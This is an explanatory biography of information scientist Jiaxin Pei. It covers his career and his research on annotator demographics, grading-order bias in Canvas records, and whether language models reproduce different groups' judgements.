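# Jiaxin Pei: career and research from Michigan to Stanford and Texas

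## Pei's career from Wuhan to Michigan, Stanford and Texas

Jiaxin Pei is an information scientist who studies how people judge language and whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems reproduce those judgements. He has been an assistant professor in the School of Information at the University of Texas at Austin since August 2026. Before that, he earned a doctorate at the University of Michigan and held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford University. Much of his work concerns language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language.

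He works in two overlapping fields. Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that builds systems that analyse or generate human language, such as spam filters and chatbots. Computational social science uses large digital records, such as social media posts or emails, to study how people behave. A researcher in both fields might build a program that estimates how polite a message is, then run it on millions of messages to see who is polite to whom.

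### Wuhan and the internships

Pei told the University of Michigan School of Information for a profile that his interest in technology began in 2013, when he was at secondary school and smartphone apps were changing how people travelled and found places to stay (UMSI, 2023). He graduated in computer science from Wuhan University in 2019, according to *Jiaxin Pei*, his faculty biography at UT Austin's School of Information. By then he had published his first conference paper, written with Chenliang Li in 2018, on programs that generate replies in conversation. A 2019 paper was about recognising the places that people mention in tweets.

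Pei lists six research stays and internships, three before the doctorate and three during it.

| Dates | Host | Group and supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sep 2018 | Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | Data Management and Analytics Lab; Aixin Sun |
| Nov 2018–Mar 2019 | Northeastern University, Boston | Natural language processing; Lu Wang |
| Mar–Aug 2019 | Tencent AI Lab, Shenzhen | Natural language processing; Yan Wang |
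| Jun–Aug 2020 | Bell Labs, Cambridge, UK | Social Dynamics; Luca Maria Aiello, Sanja Šćepanović, Daniele Quercia |
| Jan–Jul 2022 | Snap Research, Santa Monica | Computational Social Science; Francesco Barbieri, Vítor Silva Sousa |
| May–Aug 2023 | Bloomberg AI, New York | Knowledge Extraction; Xinyu Hua, Soumya Vadlamannati |

Several of these stays led to joint papers. Pei wrote with Sun and Li on sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinions in text. Both Snap mentors worked with him and Jurgens to organise a 2023 competition in which research teams built systems to estimate how intimate tweets in several languages are. His Bloomberg mentors co-wrote a 2024 paper with him on detecting risks to companies from news reports.

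### The Michigan doctorate

Pei began his doctorate in September 2019, when Blablablab, the research group of his adviser David Jurgens, welcomed him as a new student. (The name is short for "Bringing together Language and Behavior for Large-scale Analytical Breakthroughs".) Jurgens dates the start to autumn 2018 in his CV, but the later date is more likely because Pei spent that autumn in Singapore and Boston and had not yet finished his first degree.

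Jurgens holds a bachelor's degree in philosophy and political science and a doctorate in computer science. He came to Michigan in 2017 after postdoctoral work at McGill and Stanford. That year he co-wrote a study of police body-camera footage that found racial disparities in how respectfully officers spoke to drivers. He also had a long-standing interest in how researchers collect labels from people. In 2014 he had published a method for building labelling tasks into video games, and in April 2023 Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants online, gave him $10,000 for work on "demographically-aware crowdsourcing". The same year he and Pei released POPQUORN, a dataset that records each rating and who gave it.

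Jurgens and Pei also co-wrote a 2020 study of intimacy in language, their first paper together. With Jun Li of Michigan's Ross School of Business and Zhihan (Helen) Wang, Pei analysed marks that teachers had entered in a university's online grading system. The teachers made these judgements as part of their ordinary jobs, rather than as recruits in a research task. The study also took Pei outside language research. He lists 2023 presentations of it at conferences on information systems and operations research, and the paper is due to appear in the journal *Management Science*.

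Four awards followed from the Michigan years, and Pei, in *Recent Preprints*, his publication list, ties each to a paper:

- the grading study won Best Student Paper at EAAMO, a conference on fairness and access in algorithms;
- POTATO, the open-source labelling software of which Pei is the core developer, won Best Demo Paper in 2024 at HCOMP, a conference on human computation and crowdsourcing;
- a study of how scientific findings change as they pass into news and social media received an honourable mention at the 2023 International Conference on Computational Social Science, which Jurgens counts as a place among the top five submissions;
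- a study of how people in online communities match one another's writing style won Best Paper at a 2023 workshop on social influence in conversations.

The last of these came out of a two-day "Research Jam" involving the whole laboratory, and nine of its ten authors share equal credit, so it reflects the group's work more than Pei's alone.

In October 2023, a year before he finished, Pei told UMSI, "My research ambition is to create fair and socially responsible technology." He added that he cared about the human being as well as the technology. This aim is broad, but the profile gave two specific examples, POTATO and POPQUORN. UMSI presented them as ways for social media and AI companies to take account of people's different perspectives and so reduce unintended bias.

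### The Stanford fellowship

Pei received his doctorate in 2024 and became a postdoctoral fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). His Stanford HAI biography from that time gives his title as "DEL Postdoctoral Fellow", after the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. He also belonged to the university's natural language processing group. Pei says he worked with Alex "Sandy" Pentland, Diyi Yang and Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford.

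Brynjolfsson is an economist who studies how digital technology affects work and productivity. He had run a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) before the Digital Economy Lab joined Stanford HAI in 2020, and the Digital Economy Lab's staff planned from the start to work with MIT, industry and other Stanford groups, according to The Stanford Daily's *Digital Economy Lab to join Stanford HAI Institute* (2020). Pei worked with him on how much it costs to use AI agents for a task and which jobs they might automate. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps on someone's behalf.

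Yang's work was the closest of the three to Pei's earlier research. The Stanford NLP Group lists her conference roles, including area chair for computational social science and general chair of a 2022 conference on web and social media. She had already argued, in a paper with Jurgens, that language technology should take account of the social setting in which people use it. Her papers with Pei are about agents at work, including whether coding agents can cooperate as teammates.

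Pentland became Pei's most frequent co-author. He is a professor at MIT and leads work on digital society at Stanford HAI and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, according to the lab's *Sandy Pentland*. He co-wrote eight of the thirteen recent preprints in Pei's publication list. Most of the eight deal with agents that negotiate, spend money or act under a person's authority. Two deal with public deliberation, in which many people discuss a question and software helps gather their views.

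Pei's description of his aims also changed. During the fellowship, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Jiaxin Pei* described his ambition as making human communication "more effective and constructive" through AI systems and the analysis of large collections of messages. On his home page, written shortly before he left Stanford, he listed five research directions, including collecting and annotating data for language models, standards for AI agents, and systems that help groups make decisions.

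### The Texas post

The UT Austin School of Information announced on 24 September 2025 that it had hired Pei and Chan Young Park, who both research language models (*Drs. Chan Young Park and Jiaxin Pei to Join iSchool Faculty*, 2025). Pei started in August 2026. The school published its welcome, *Chan Young Park, Jiaxin Pei Add to iSchool’s Human-Centered AI Expertise* (2026), as the university was launching a new School of Computing. Pei hopes the new school will bring together researchers who use different methods. He plans to work with the university's language processing group, its Machine Learning Laboratory and two centres for large-scale computing. Before the move, he listed three doctoral students, one of whom he advises jointly with Yizhong Wang.

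His first course, "Building Large Language Model Applications", began in autumn 2026. It follows the model of Y Combinator, a Californian programme that funds and coaches new companies, and gives students fifteen weeks to turn an idea into a product they could show to investors. Pei developed the concept while living in the San Francisco Bay Area, and on his home page he invited investors and company founders to collaborate or sponsor. The course is more practical than the measurement studies that made up his doctorate. His remarks in the August 2026 announcement concerned AI agents and the interests they serve.

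Park, the other new arrival, works on a subject closer to those earlier studies. She and Jurgens co-wrote ValueScope with others, a 2024 project that infers the unwritten norms of online communities from how members react to posts. Her autumn course covers the stage of training in which human preferences shape a language model.

### Annotation and the training of language models

An annotation is a label or rating that a person gives to a piece of text. For example, an annotator might rate each comment in a series for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Researchers use annotations to train or test AI systems. Annotators often work online for a small payment.

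A program that learns from labelled examples usually needs one answer per example, so researchers ask several people to label the same text and merge their answers by majority vote or averaging. Careless clicks and misreadings then tend to cancel out. If a question has a correct answer and each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time, a majority of three annotators will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896), and a majority of five about 94%. Researchers call the merged answer the "ground truth" and treat it as fact when they score a system against it.

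This works when disagreement is error. On a subjective task, such as rating offensiveness, people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. If half the annotators rate a comment 1 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3, a rating that nobody chose. If 30% of readers find a remark offensive and 70% do not, a majority vote will probably mark it as harmless, and recruiting more annotators from the same population only makes that result more certain. If the 30% come mainly from one age or ethnic group, the merged label will leave out that group's view, even though a different mix of annotators could have reversed the label.

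Some disagreement between annotators is carelessness, so keeping every label separate doesn't fully solve the problem. Researchers now also study how to tell careless labels from genuine disagreement. In 2025 Jurgens and two colleagues published NUTMEG, a method for identifying ground truth when whole groups of annotators disagree systematically. Blablablab offers it as an alternative to an older technique.

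Human judgements of this kind also shape chatbots. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The result can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Further training then works towards alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions and values. In one common method, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a second system, a reward model, that gives every answer a numerical score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

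P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that about 73% of people will choose A. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

In this basic form, the score is the same for every reader. If 70% of the raters prefer A, the reward model will score A higher by about 0.85 points, and further training will push the language model towards A for all users, including those who resemble the other 30%. Park objects to this on principle. "Most alignment today optimizes for the preferences of an 'average' human," she told the UT Austin School of Information, and she believes no such person exists. In ValueScope, she and her colleagues instead trained reward models on the upvotes and downvotes of particular communities, so that each score reflected one community's norms. They found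 that around the 2020 US election, communities on both sides of politics came to value humour and supportiveness more, then drifted back.

The choice of raters also matters when developers test the finished model. If the same sort of people label both the training data and the test data, a model can score well and still fail to predict what everyone else finds offensive.

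## Doctoral studies based on human ratings and grading records

Pei's first papers with Jurgens followed the usual practice of merging several people's judgements of a text into one score and training a program to predict it. POPQUORN (2023) made the differences between the people giving such judgements its subject.

### Scores for intimacy and certainty

Rating scales are awkward for a quality such as intimacy, since one person's 4 may be another's 3. Pei and Jurgens (2020), in *Quantifying Intimacy in Language*, therefore used comparisons. Two trained annotators looked at four questions at a time, most of them from Reddit, and picked the most and the least intimate. Those two picks settle five of the six possible pairings and leave open only the order of the middle two. Each question came up in at least 12 sets of four, and an algorithm converted the picks into scores from −1 to 1 for 2,397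 questions. As a check, Pei and Jurgens split the sets at random into two halves and scored the questions from each half separately. The two lists of scores had a correlation of 0.78. (A correlation of 1 means that two lists of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

They then trained a language model on the scores. Its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the human scores for Reddit questions not used in training, and at 0.52 for film dialogue. They ran it on 80.5 million questions from Reddit, Twitter, books and films, and found that Twitter users asked close contacts and complete strangers more intimate questions than they asked acquaintances. Psychologists had described the same pattern offline, where people confide in strangers on trains. Questions from one man to another were the least intimate, even in books by women.

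All 80.5 million scores are extrapolated from the judgements of two people, so any view of intimacy that the two shared affects the results. For the tweet competition, described in *SemEval 2023 Task 9*, Pei, Silva and colleagues (2022) used a much wider pool of raters. Seven people rated each tweet from 1 to 5 in their first language, and the final dataset had 13,372 tweets in ten languages. With all ten languages combined, averages from random halves of the ratings correlated at 0.68.

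Some of that agreement may come from two cleaning steps that remove real minority views along with careless ratings. Pei and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest rating of every tweet that had at least five. In the four languages they reserved for testing, they also discarded tweets whose ratings still varied widely, including 40% of the Hindi ones.

Pei and Jurgens (2021) returned to direct ratings in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*. Trained annotators used a six-point scale to rate how certain a scientific finding sounded. In a separate round, they marked six aspects of the finding as certain, uncertain or absent: number, extent, probability, condition, the author's framing, and suggestions for action. For example, a sentence that gives a vaccine a 76% chance of working is certain about the number and uncertain about the probability.

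Researchers had usually measured uncertainty by counting hedges, words such as "might" and "possibly". The hedge count correlated at only 0.55 with the human ratings, so it accounts for about 30% of their variation. A sentence can express strong doubt without any listed hedge, for example by calling for more research into whether a link is causal.

Pei and Jurgens also compared 6,586 pairs of sentences, one from a news story and one from a paper's abstract, that described the same finding. The news versions sounded less certain, whereas earlier studies had found that journalists overstate science. However, a program matched the sentences by their shared words, so it will have missed stories that reworded the finding freely. If journalists who exaggerate also reword more, the comparison leaves out the stories that earlier critics had in mind.

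### POTATO

A labelling project needs a website that shows people the texts, stores their answers and tracks who gave which. *POTATO* (Pei, Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues, 2022) describes a free tool that the Michigan group built for this and had used for two years, including for the intimacy and certainty studies. A researcher writes a short file that names the data and the type of question, such as checkboxes, a rating scale or best-and-worst picks, and POTATO generates the site. It also connects to Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for small online tasks.

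Several features of POTATO help researchers assess the annotators as well as the texts. Researchers can start a project with a qualifying test and insert attention checks at random, such as an instruction to select the number 3. POTATO also times each annotator and can include survey questions, including demographic ones, before or after the task. Pei and colleagues compared POTATO with nine other tools and found that none had any of these features.

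They also report that POTATO speeds up labelling, especially of long documents. The evidence is weak because they timed only one annotator, who had already labelled more than a thousand examples of each task.

### POPQUORN's design and results

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens used POTATO and its survey pages to collect 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people on Prolific. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and race. The annotations covered four tasks that differ in how much room they leave for opinion.

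| Task | What each person did | People | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Rated Reddit comments from 1 to 5 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Reading comprehension | Marked the answer to a question in a passage | 459 | 4,576 |
| Rewriting | Made work emails more polite | 257 | 2,346 |
| Politeness | Rated original and rewritten emails from 1 to 5 | 506 | 25,042 |

The comments came from Ruddit, an older dataset that already had offensiveness scores, and the emails came from executives at Enron, the failed US energy company. The last task also served as a check on the rewriting. The rewritten emails averaged 3.6 for politeness, compared with 2.8 for the originals.

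Each annotator saw only some of the texts. A group that happened to receive harsher comments would give higher offensiveness ratings even if it judged exactly as everyone else did. Pei and Jurgens therefore fitted a regression, a formula that splits each rating into parts:

rating = baseline + effects of the rater's gender, race, age and education + adjustment for the text + error

The adjustment absorbs how offensive or polite a text is in general. The remaining effects then compare different groups on the same text.

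For offensiveness, with Asian annotators as the reference group, the coefficient was +0.184 for Black annotators and −0.104 for White annotators. If Asian annotators of a given gender, age and education would rate a comment 2.90 on average, the model predicts an average of 3.08 from otherwise similar Black annotators and 2.80 from White ones. This gap of 0.288 points is what would result if 29 in every 100 Black annotators rated the comment one point higher than similar White annotators and the rest rated it the same. The gap is small on a scale from 1 to 5, but a website that hid comments scoring 3 or more would hide this one if it used the Black annotators' ratings and keep it if it used the White annotators' ratings.

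Offensiveness ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or across education levels. Annotators over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged ones.

Politeness ratings did vary with education. Compared with people whose education ended at high school, those with a college degree rated the same email 0.145 points lower and those with a graduate degree 0.135 points lower. Pei and Jurgens suggest that higher-status readers view the same message differently. In reading comprehension, education had a smaller effect than race or age, and the group differences followed known inequalities in American schooling. Because the comprehension questions have correct answers, those differences are in accuracy, whereas Pei and Jurgens treat differences on the subjective tasks as valid views.

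Black annotators also rated emails as more polite than Asian annotators did, by 0.192 points, and than White annotators did, by 0.132 points. They therefore gave higher numbers both when a high number meant "offensive" and when it meant "polite". Part of the racial gap in ratings could come from how people use a rating scale rather than from what they think of the text. Asking a question with the scale reversed would help separate the two.

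### Two problems with the estimates

Each annotator rated 50 comments or emails, and some people are stricter than others about everything they read. Fifty ratings from one strict person therefore give little information about the group. The regression adjusts for the text but not for the individual annotator, so it treats those ratings almost as if fifty different people had given them. This makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

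A standard formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. When each person supplies *m* ratings and personal habit accounts for a share *ρ* of the variation left over, the variance of a group estimate grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 50 ratings and an assumed share of 10%, the factor is 5.9, and the true margin of error is about 2.4 times as wide as the reported one. After that correction to the politeness results, the effect of a college degree would remain clearly significant and the difference between Black and Asian annotators would remain barely significant, but the small difference between women and men (0.042 points) would no longer be significant.

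The age results suggest that the problem is real. Compared with the youngest annotators, people aged 25 to 29 rated emails 0.29 points higher, those aged 30 to 34 only 0.08 higher, and those aged 35 to 39 0.17 higher. Attitudes to politeness are unlikely to rise and fall like this from one five-year bracket to the next. With roughly fifty people in each bracket, a few unusually strict or generous raters could produce the pattern.

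The second problem concerns Ruddit, whose scores correlated at 0.66 with the average ratings of White annotators in POPQUORN, but only at about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that Ruddit may largely reflect White annotators' views of what is offensive. But an average over fewer people contains more noise, which lowers the correlation regardless of the group's views.

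The Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Agreement between annotators on offensiveness, which can stand in for *r*, was 0.29 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Comments received 8.7 ratings on average. In a sample that mirrors the US population, that might mean six White raters and one Black rater per comment, counts assumed here for illustration. The White average would then have a reliability of 0.71 and the single Black rating 0.29. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so even if both groups held identical views, a correlation of 0.66 for White annotators would fall to 0.66 × √(0.29/0.71), or about 0.42, for Black annotators.

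That is almost exactly the difference Pei and Jurgens found. Ruddit may still lean towards White readers, but these correlations cannot show that it does. A fairer test would draw the same number of raters from each group for every comment. Even then, a correlation would not detect a constant difference between the groups. If Black annotators rated every comment 0.288 points higher than White annotators did, both groups' averages would correlate equally strongly with Ruddit's scores. The regression is therefore better evidence of a racial gap than the comparison with Ruddit.

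Commenting on the study in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Building reliable AI models requires understanding the people behind the datasets* (2023), Pei said that when only one part of the population labels the data, "the resulting AI system may not represent the average viewpoint". Jurgens argued that even a representative sample marginalises some groups if developers ignore the differences within it. Researchers have since used POPQUORN to test whether language models can reproduce different groups' judgements.

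### The Canvas grading records

Unlike the ratings in POPQUORN, which had no consequences for the people who wrote the texts, the university marks that Pei studied with Wang and Li affected real students. The marks came from Canvas, an online coursework system that shows graders submissions in alphabetical order of surname unless they change the setting.

Pei, Wang and Li (2023) used grading records from one large public university in the United States between 2014 and 2022 for *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*. Removing pass/fail tasks, attendance marks and similar entries from the 30 million human-graded records left about 10 million. The forthcoming journal version covers 70 million records, and Pei lists Wang as its first author. The effect sizes given here are from the 2023 version.

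The study is observational, so the researchers analysed the orders graders had used and did not assign any. They measured each score against the others for the same assignment, then compared scores at different positions in each grader's queue, controlling for students' backgrounds and other grades and for differences between graders. Scores fell steadily along the queue. Submissions in positions 11 to 20 scored 0.05 standard deviations below the first ten, and those in positions 51 to 60 scored 0.21 below. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The drop also appeared among graders who had followed no alphabetical pattern, so differences between students with early and late surnames do not explain it.

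For the surname effect, the researchers compared graders who had worked in alphabetical order with graders whose order was almost unrelated to the alphabet. Alphabetical grading raised scores by 0.016 standard deviations for students with surnames from A to E and lowered them by 0.017 for students with surnames from U to Z. The paper's text gives figures about ten times as large, but its regression table and chart both show the smaller ones, so the text apparently has a misplaced decimal point.

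Press reports also fit the smaller figures. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* put the effect at 0.3 points out of 100 in each direction, and The Hechinger Report gave the equivalent total gap of 0.6 points. That gap equals 0.033 standard deviations if the standard deviation is about 18 points, which is plausible for coursework. The larger figures would require a standard deviation of about two points.

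The surname effect is much smaller than the order effect because a surname only loosely determines a student's place in the queue. A quarter of the submissions from students with surnames from U to Z were among the first ten a grader marked, and only 3% were in positions 51 to 60. Li told the University of Michigan School of Information about a student whose surname starts with W and who asked for the paper so that he could blame his grades on his name, but on these figures his name would explain about a third of a point.

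The best evidence that grading order causes the gap comes from graders who worked from Z to A. In their grading, students at the end of the alphabet had the advantage. A real difference in ability between surname groups would not reverse with the grading order.

Later submissions also received more negative and less polite comments, which the researchers measured with language models trained on human ratings. These submissions drew more complaints and requests for regrading, which Pei and colleagues take as a sign that the quality of grading declines. The complaint result needs caution because the researchers defined a submission's position by the latest time at which its grade changed. If a student complained and the teacher corrected the mark, the submission moved to the end of the queue, so some complaints may have caused the late position rather than followed from it. In the surname comparison,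 which avoids this problem, the effects on complaints were tiny and mostly not significant for the last letters of the alphabet.

Grading records can reveal effects that a rating task like POPQUORN would miss. With so many records, researchers can detect a difference of a few hundredths of a standard deviation and trace it to a default software setting. In POPQUORN's politeness task, annotators saw their emails in random order, which spreads any effect of position across all the emails and hides it.

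But POPQUORN has several people's opinions of the same text, whereas a student's essay usually gets one mark from one grader. The Canvas study can therefore show that scores drift on average as graders work through the queue, but not which individual marks were wrong. It also covers only one university, and the researchers say laboratory experiments would be needed to find out whether tiredness is the cause.

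They recommend that grading systems shuffle submissions by default. Students graded last would still tend to score lower, but they would be different students each time.

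## Experiments on whether language models reproduce people's judgements

Sociodemographic prompting means asking a language model to answer as a person of a stated gender, race, age or education would. If it worked, one model could stand in for annotators from many groups, including groups that are hard to recruit. Researchers can test this with POPQUORN, which records how annotators from each group rated the same texts.

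### Nine models on POPQUORN

Sun, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran this check in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, which reached its final published form in 2025. They asked nine language models to rate POPQUORN's comments for offensiveness and its emails for politeness, both from 1 to 5. The first prompts named no group. For each text and each group of annotators, they calculated

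error = |model's rating − group's average rating|.

If a model rates a comment 2, and the comment averages 2.2 among White annotators and 2.6 among Black annotators, the model's error is 0.2 for White annotators and 0.6 for Black annotators. A regression then compared these errors between groups on the same texts.

On politeness, all nine models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', by 0.07 to 0.27 points. They were also further from Asian annotators' ratings than from White annotators', by 0.11 to 0.21 points. Sun and colleagues describe the same pattern for offensiveness, but their regression results contain exceptions. Six models' ratings were significantly further from Black annotators' than from White annotators', Mistral and Qwen showed no clear difference, and the smaller of two Tulu models was closer to Black annotators.

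The objection to POPQUORN's comparison with Ruddit also applies to these gaps. Fewer Black and Asian annotators rated each text, so their averages contain more noise. Suppose all groups judge a comment alike, and both individual ratings and the model's predictions vary around that shared judgement with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of one point. The model would then differ by an average of 0.86 points from the mean rating of six White annotators and by 1.13 from the rating of a single Black annotator. The number of raters alone would produce that 0.27-point difference, and nearly all the gaps in the study are no larger.

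In the second part of the study, the prompt named a group, for example with a question about how offensive a White person would find the text. This comparison is fairer because it compares the ratings with and without the group to the same people's average. The table shows the number of models whose errors changed significantly.

| Group named | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8 better, 0 worse | 0 better, 4 worse |
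| Black | 3 better, 3 worse | 2 better, 5 worse |
| Asian | 5 better, 1 worse | 2 better, 4 worse |

Naming a group reduced error on offensiveness most reliably when the group was White. The largest increases in error for Black annotators, 0.31 and 0.27 points, came from Mistral and Qwen, two of the newest models in the study. At least one of the improvements is doubtful. GPT-3.5's error for Black annotators fell by 0.18 points on offensiveness, but 71% of its responses to those prompts were invalid, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group.

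All nine models date from 2022 to 2024 and are several generations behind the systems in use in late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how those systems would score.

### Training a model on individual annotators

Prompting might fail because a model has seen too few examples of how people with different backgrounds rate texts, so Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such examples in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets with 147,297 annotations by 2,614 annotators. Three of the tasks came from Pei's work: rating offensiveness and politeness, both from POPQUORN, and the intimacy of English tweets. The other two were rating the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets.

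The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, to predict the exact rating that a particular annotator gave a particular text. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's race, age, gender and education, or an identifying number for the annotator, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times and gave every point on the rating scale equal weight in scoring, so a model gains little by always predicting the most common rating.

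They divided the data in two ways. The first split tested the model on new texts rated by annotators from the training data. For offensiveness, the model was trained on 1,050 comments and then predicted the same 262 people's ratings of 300 others. The second split tested it on new annotators. It was trained on ratings from 183 people and predicted those of 53 others, often for comments already in the training data.

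With familiar annotators, demographic details improved the predictions on all five tasks, but the identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made little further difference. With new annotators, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that an annotator's race, gender, age and education were often enough, together, to identify that person. Among the 506 politeness annotators, 24 were White women in their sixties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian woman of the same age and education. A model that learns from this dataset how the second group rates emails has learned only how that one woman rates them.

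To test this, they compared annotators who had unique profiles with those who had the most common ones. Demographics helped most with the unique profiles and brought no consistent gain with the common ones. The researchers raise the possibility that people with rare profiles have also had experiences that shape their ratings more strongly, which this comparison cannot rule out.

The failure with new annotators is less conclusive for the smaller datasets. If the 183 people in the offensiveness training data mirrored the US population, only about two dozen were Black, so a model would have little chance of separating a modest group difference from individual annotators' habits. The result was the same for the sentiment data, which had 1,036 people for training, although those annotators were all aged 50 or over.

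Models that received annotators' identifying numbers also came closer to the real spread of ratings on texts that divided the annotators. This only works for people whose earlier ratings the model has learned from, so annotators must still be recruited first. The advantage of identity over demographics may also depend on the dataset, since a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues found the reverse.

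### Group averages and individual ratings

POPQUORN found that groups rate the same texts differently, which is compatible with the finding in *Beyond Demographics* that group membership barely helps to predict a person's rating. If offensiveness ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point, POPQUORN's gap of 0.288 points means a randomly chosen Black annotator would rate a comment higher than a randomly chosen White annotator in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% if race made no difference. With equal numbers from each group, race would account for about 2% of the variation in ratings of a given comment.

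A few dozen of a person's earlier ratings show how strict they are, but their race, age, gender and education mostly do not. The ecological fallacy is inferring something about an individual from the average of a group.

This counts against using demographic prompts to imitate individual annotators. But a company that wants to know how a group would react to a comment needs only the group's combined ratings, which a model could in principle estimate without predicting any one person's ratings well.

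### A later test on 23 models

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this group-level use in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They worked independently of Pei but used his intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data, as prepared by Orlikowski and colleagues. They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Eleven were base models, trained mainly to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests.

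In one example from the paper, four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, although the women disagreed far more. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions. They took the probability that a model assigned to each of the five ratings and measured its earth mover's distance from the group's ratings:

distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|.

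Here *P*ₖ is the model's total probability for ratings of *k* or lower, and *Q*ₖ is the share of the group's ratings at *k* or lower. The distance is the amount of probability that would have to move, times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Between the men and women in the example, it is 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. Dividing by 4, the largest possible distance, and subtracting from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

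When the prompt named no group, the models matched White annotators better than Black annotators, by 0.089 on average for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A difference of 0.047 is equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one step on the rating scale.

To test whether unequal rater numbers caused the gaps, the researchers kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeated the comparison 20 times. The gaps shrank, and for base models they shrank a great deal and a few reversed. For instruction-tuned models, the racial gaps stayed positive in every case. Noise from unequal rater numbers therefore explains part of the gap, and perhaps most of it for base models, but instruction-tuned models seem to match White annotators somewhat better. The pattern is weakest on offensiveness, where three of the twelve instruction-tuned models did not match White annotators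 better than Black ones.

Black annotators' intimacy ratings were also about 0.2 points above average, which strengthens the suspicion that part of the racial difference in POPQUORN comes from how people use a rating scale.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved alignment for ten of the eleven base models. Among instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero, but alignment improved slightly for White annotators and fell for Black annotators, with the largest drop (0.074) on offensiveness. The number of raters is unlikely to explain this difference, because predictions with and without the instruction were compared with the same human ratings. A second wording of the prompt produced larger losses in alignment overall.

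The instruction raised the models' offensiveness ratings by 0.32 points, whereas Black annotators rated comments only 0.21 points above the overall average. Alignment fell because instruction-tuned models already tended to rate comments too high, so raising their ratings moved them further from the human ratings. The exaggeration alone would not have reduced alignment, since a model that started at the overall average, 0.21 points below Black annotators' ratings, would have ended up only 0.11 points above them.

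The models' initial politeness ratings were too low, at about 2.5 compared with a human average of 3.3, so prompts that raised them improved alignment even when they misrepresented the group. Asian annotators rated emails lower than average, yet telling the models to answer as an Asian person raised their ratings. For offensiveness, women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.16 points. A better score after such a prompt may therefore reflect the correction of a general error, and is weak evidence that the model reproduced the group's view.

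These models are newer than most of those Sun and colleagues tested, but their results on offensiveness are still uneven. Larger models matched annotators better overall but did not benefit more from demographic prompts than smaller ones did. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

### Whether one answer can represent many views

People usually consult a chatbot for a written answer, which can set out several views at once. Overton pluralism is the aim of including every reasonable view on a question in a single answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable.

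Pei co-wrote *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a 2026 conference paper that presents a benchmark of 60 questions, 15 on political issues such as gun control and the rest on matters such as religion, family and work. The 1,208 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, each answered three questions. For each question, they wrote their own view, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight language models represented it. They also voted on other participants' statements.

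The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. The score for a question is

coverage = viewpoints that the answer covers / all viewpoints on the question,

and a model's overall score is its average over the questions. On gun control, participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33, and the other seven models covered none. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. The two groups that o4-mini covered made up about two-thirds of participants, so its weighted score was 0.66.

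The eight models averaged 0.39 after adjustment for question difficulty. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 0.42, and Google's Gemma 3 lowest, at 0.35. Only Gemma's score differed significantly from the average. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score only to 0.69.

The low scores partly reflect how the benchmark defines a viewpoint. About 60 people answered each question, and the grouping method sometimes split them into many small groups, such as 17 on defunding the police. On tariffs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of 11 viewpoints, and only one person (1.6% of participants) held it. The unweighted score gives that person as much influence as the largest group. The threshold is also strict. If 60% of a group rate an answer 5 and the other 40% rate it 2, the average is 3.8 and the viewpoint counts as not covered, although most of the group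 felt fully represented.

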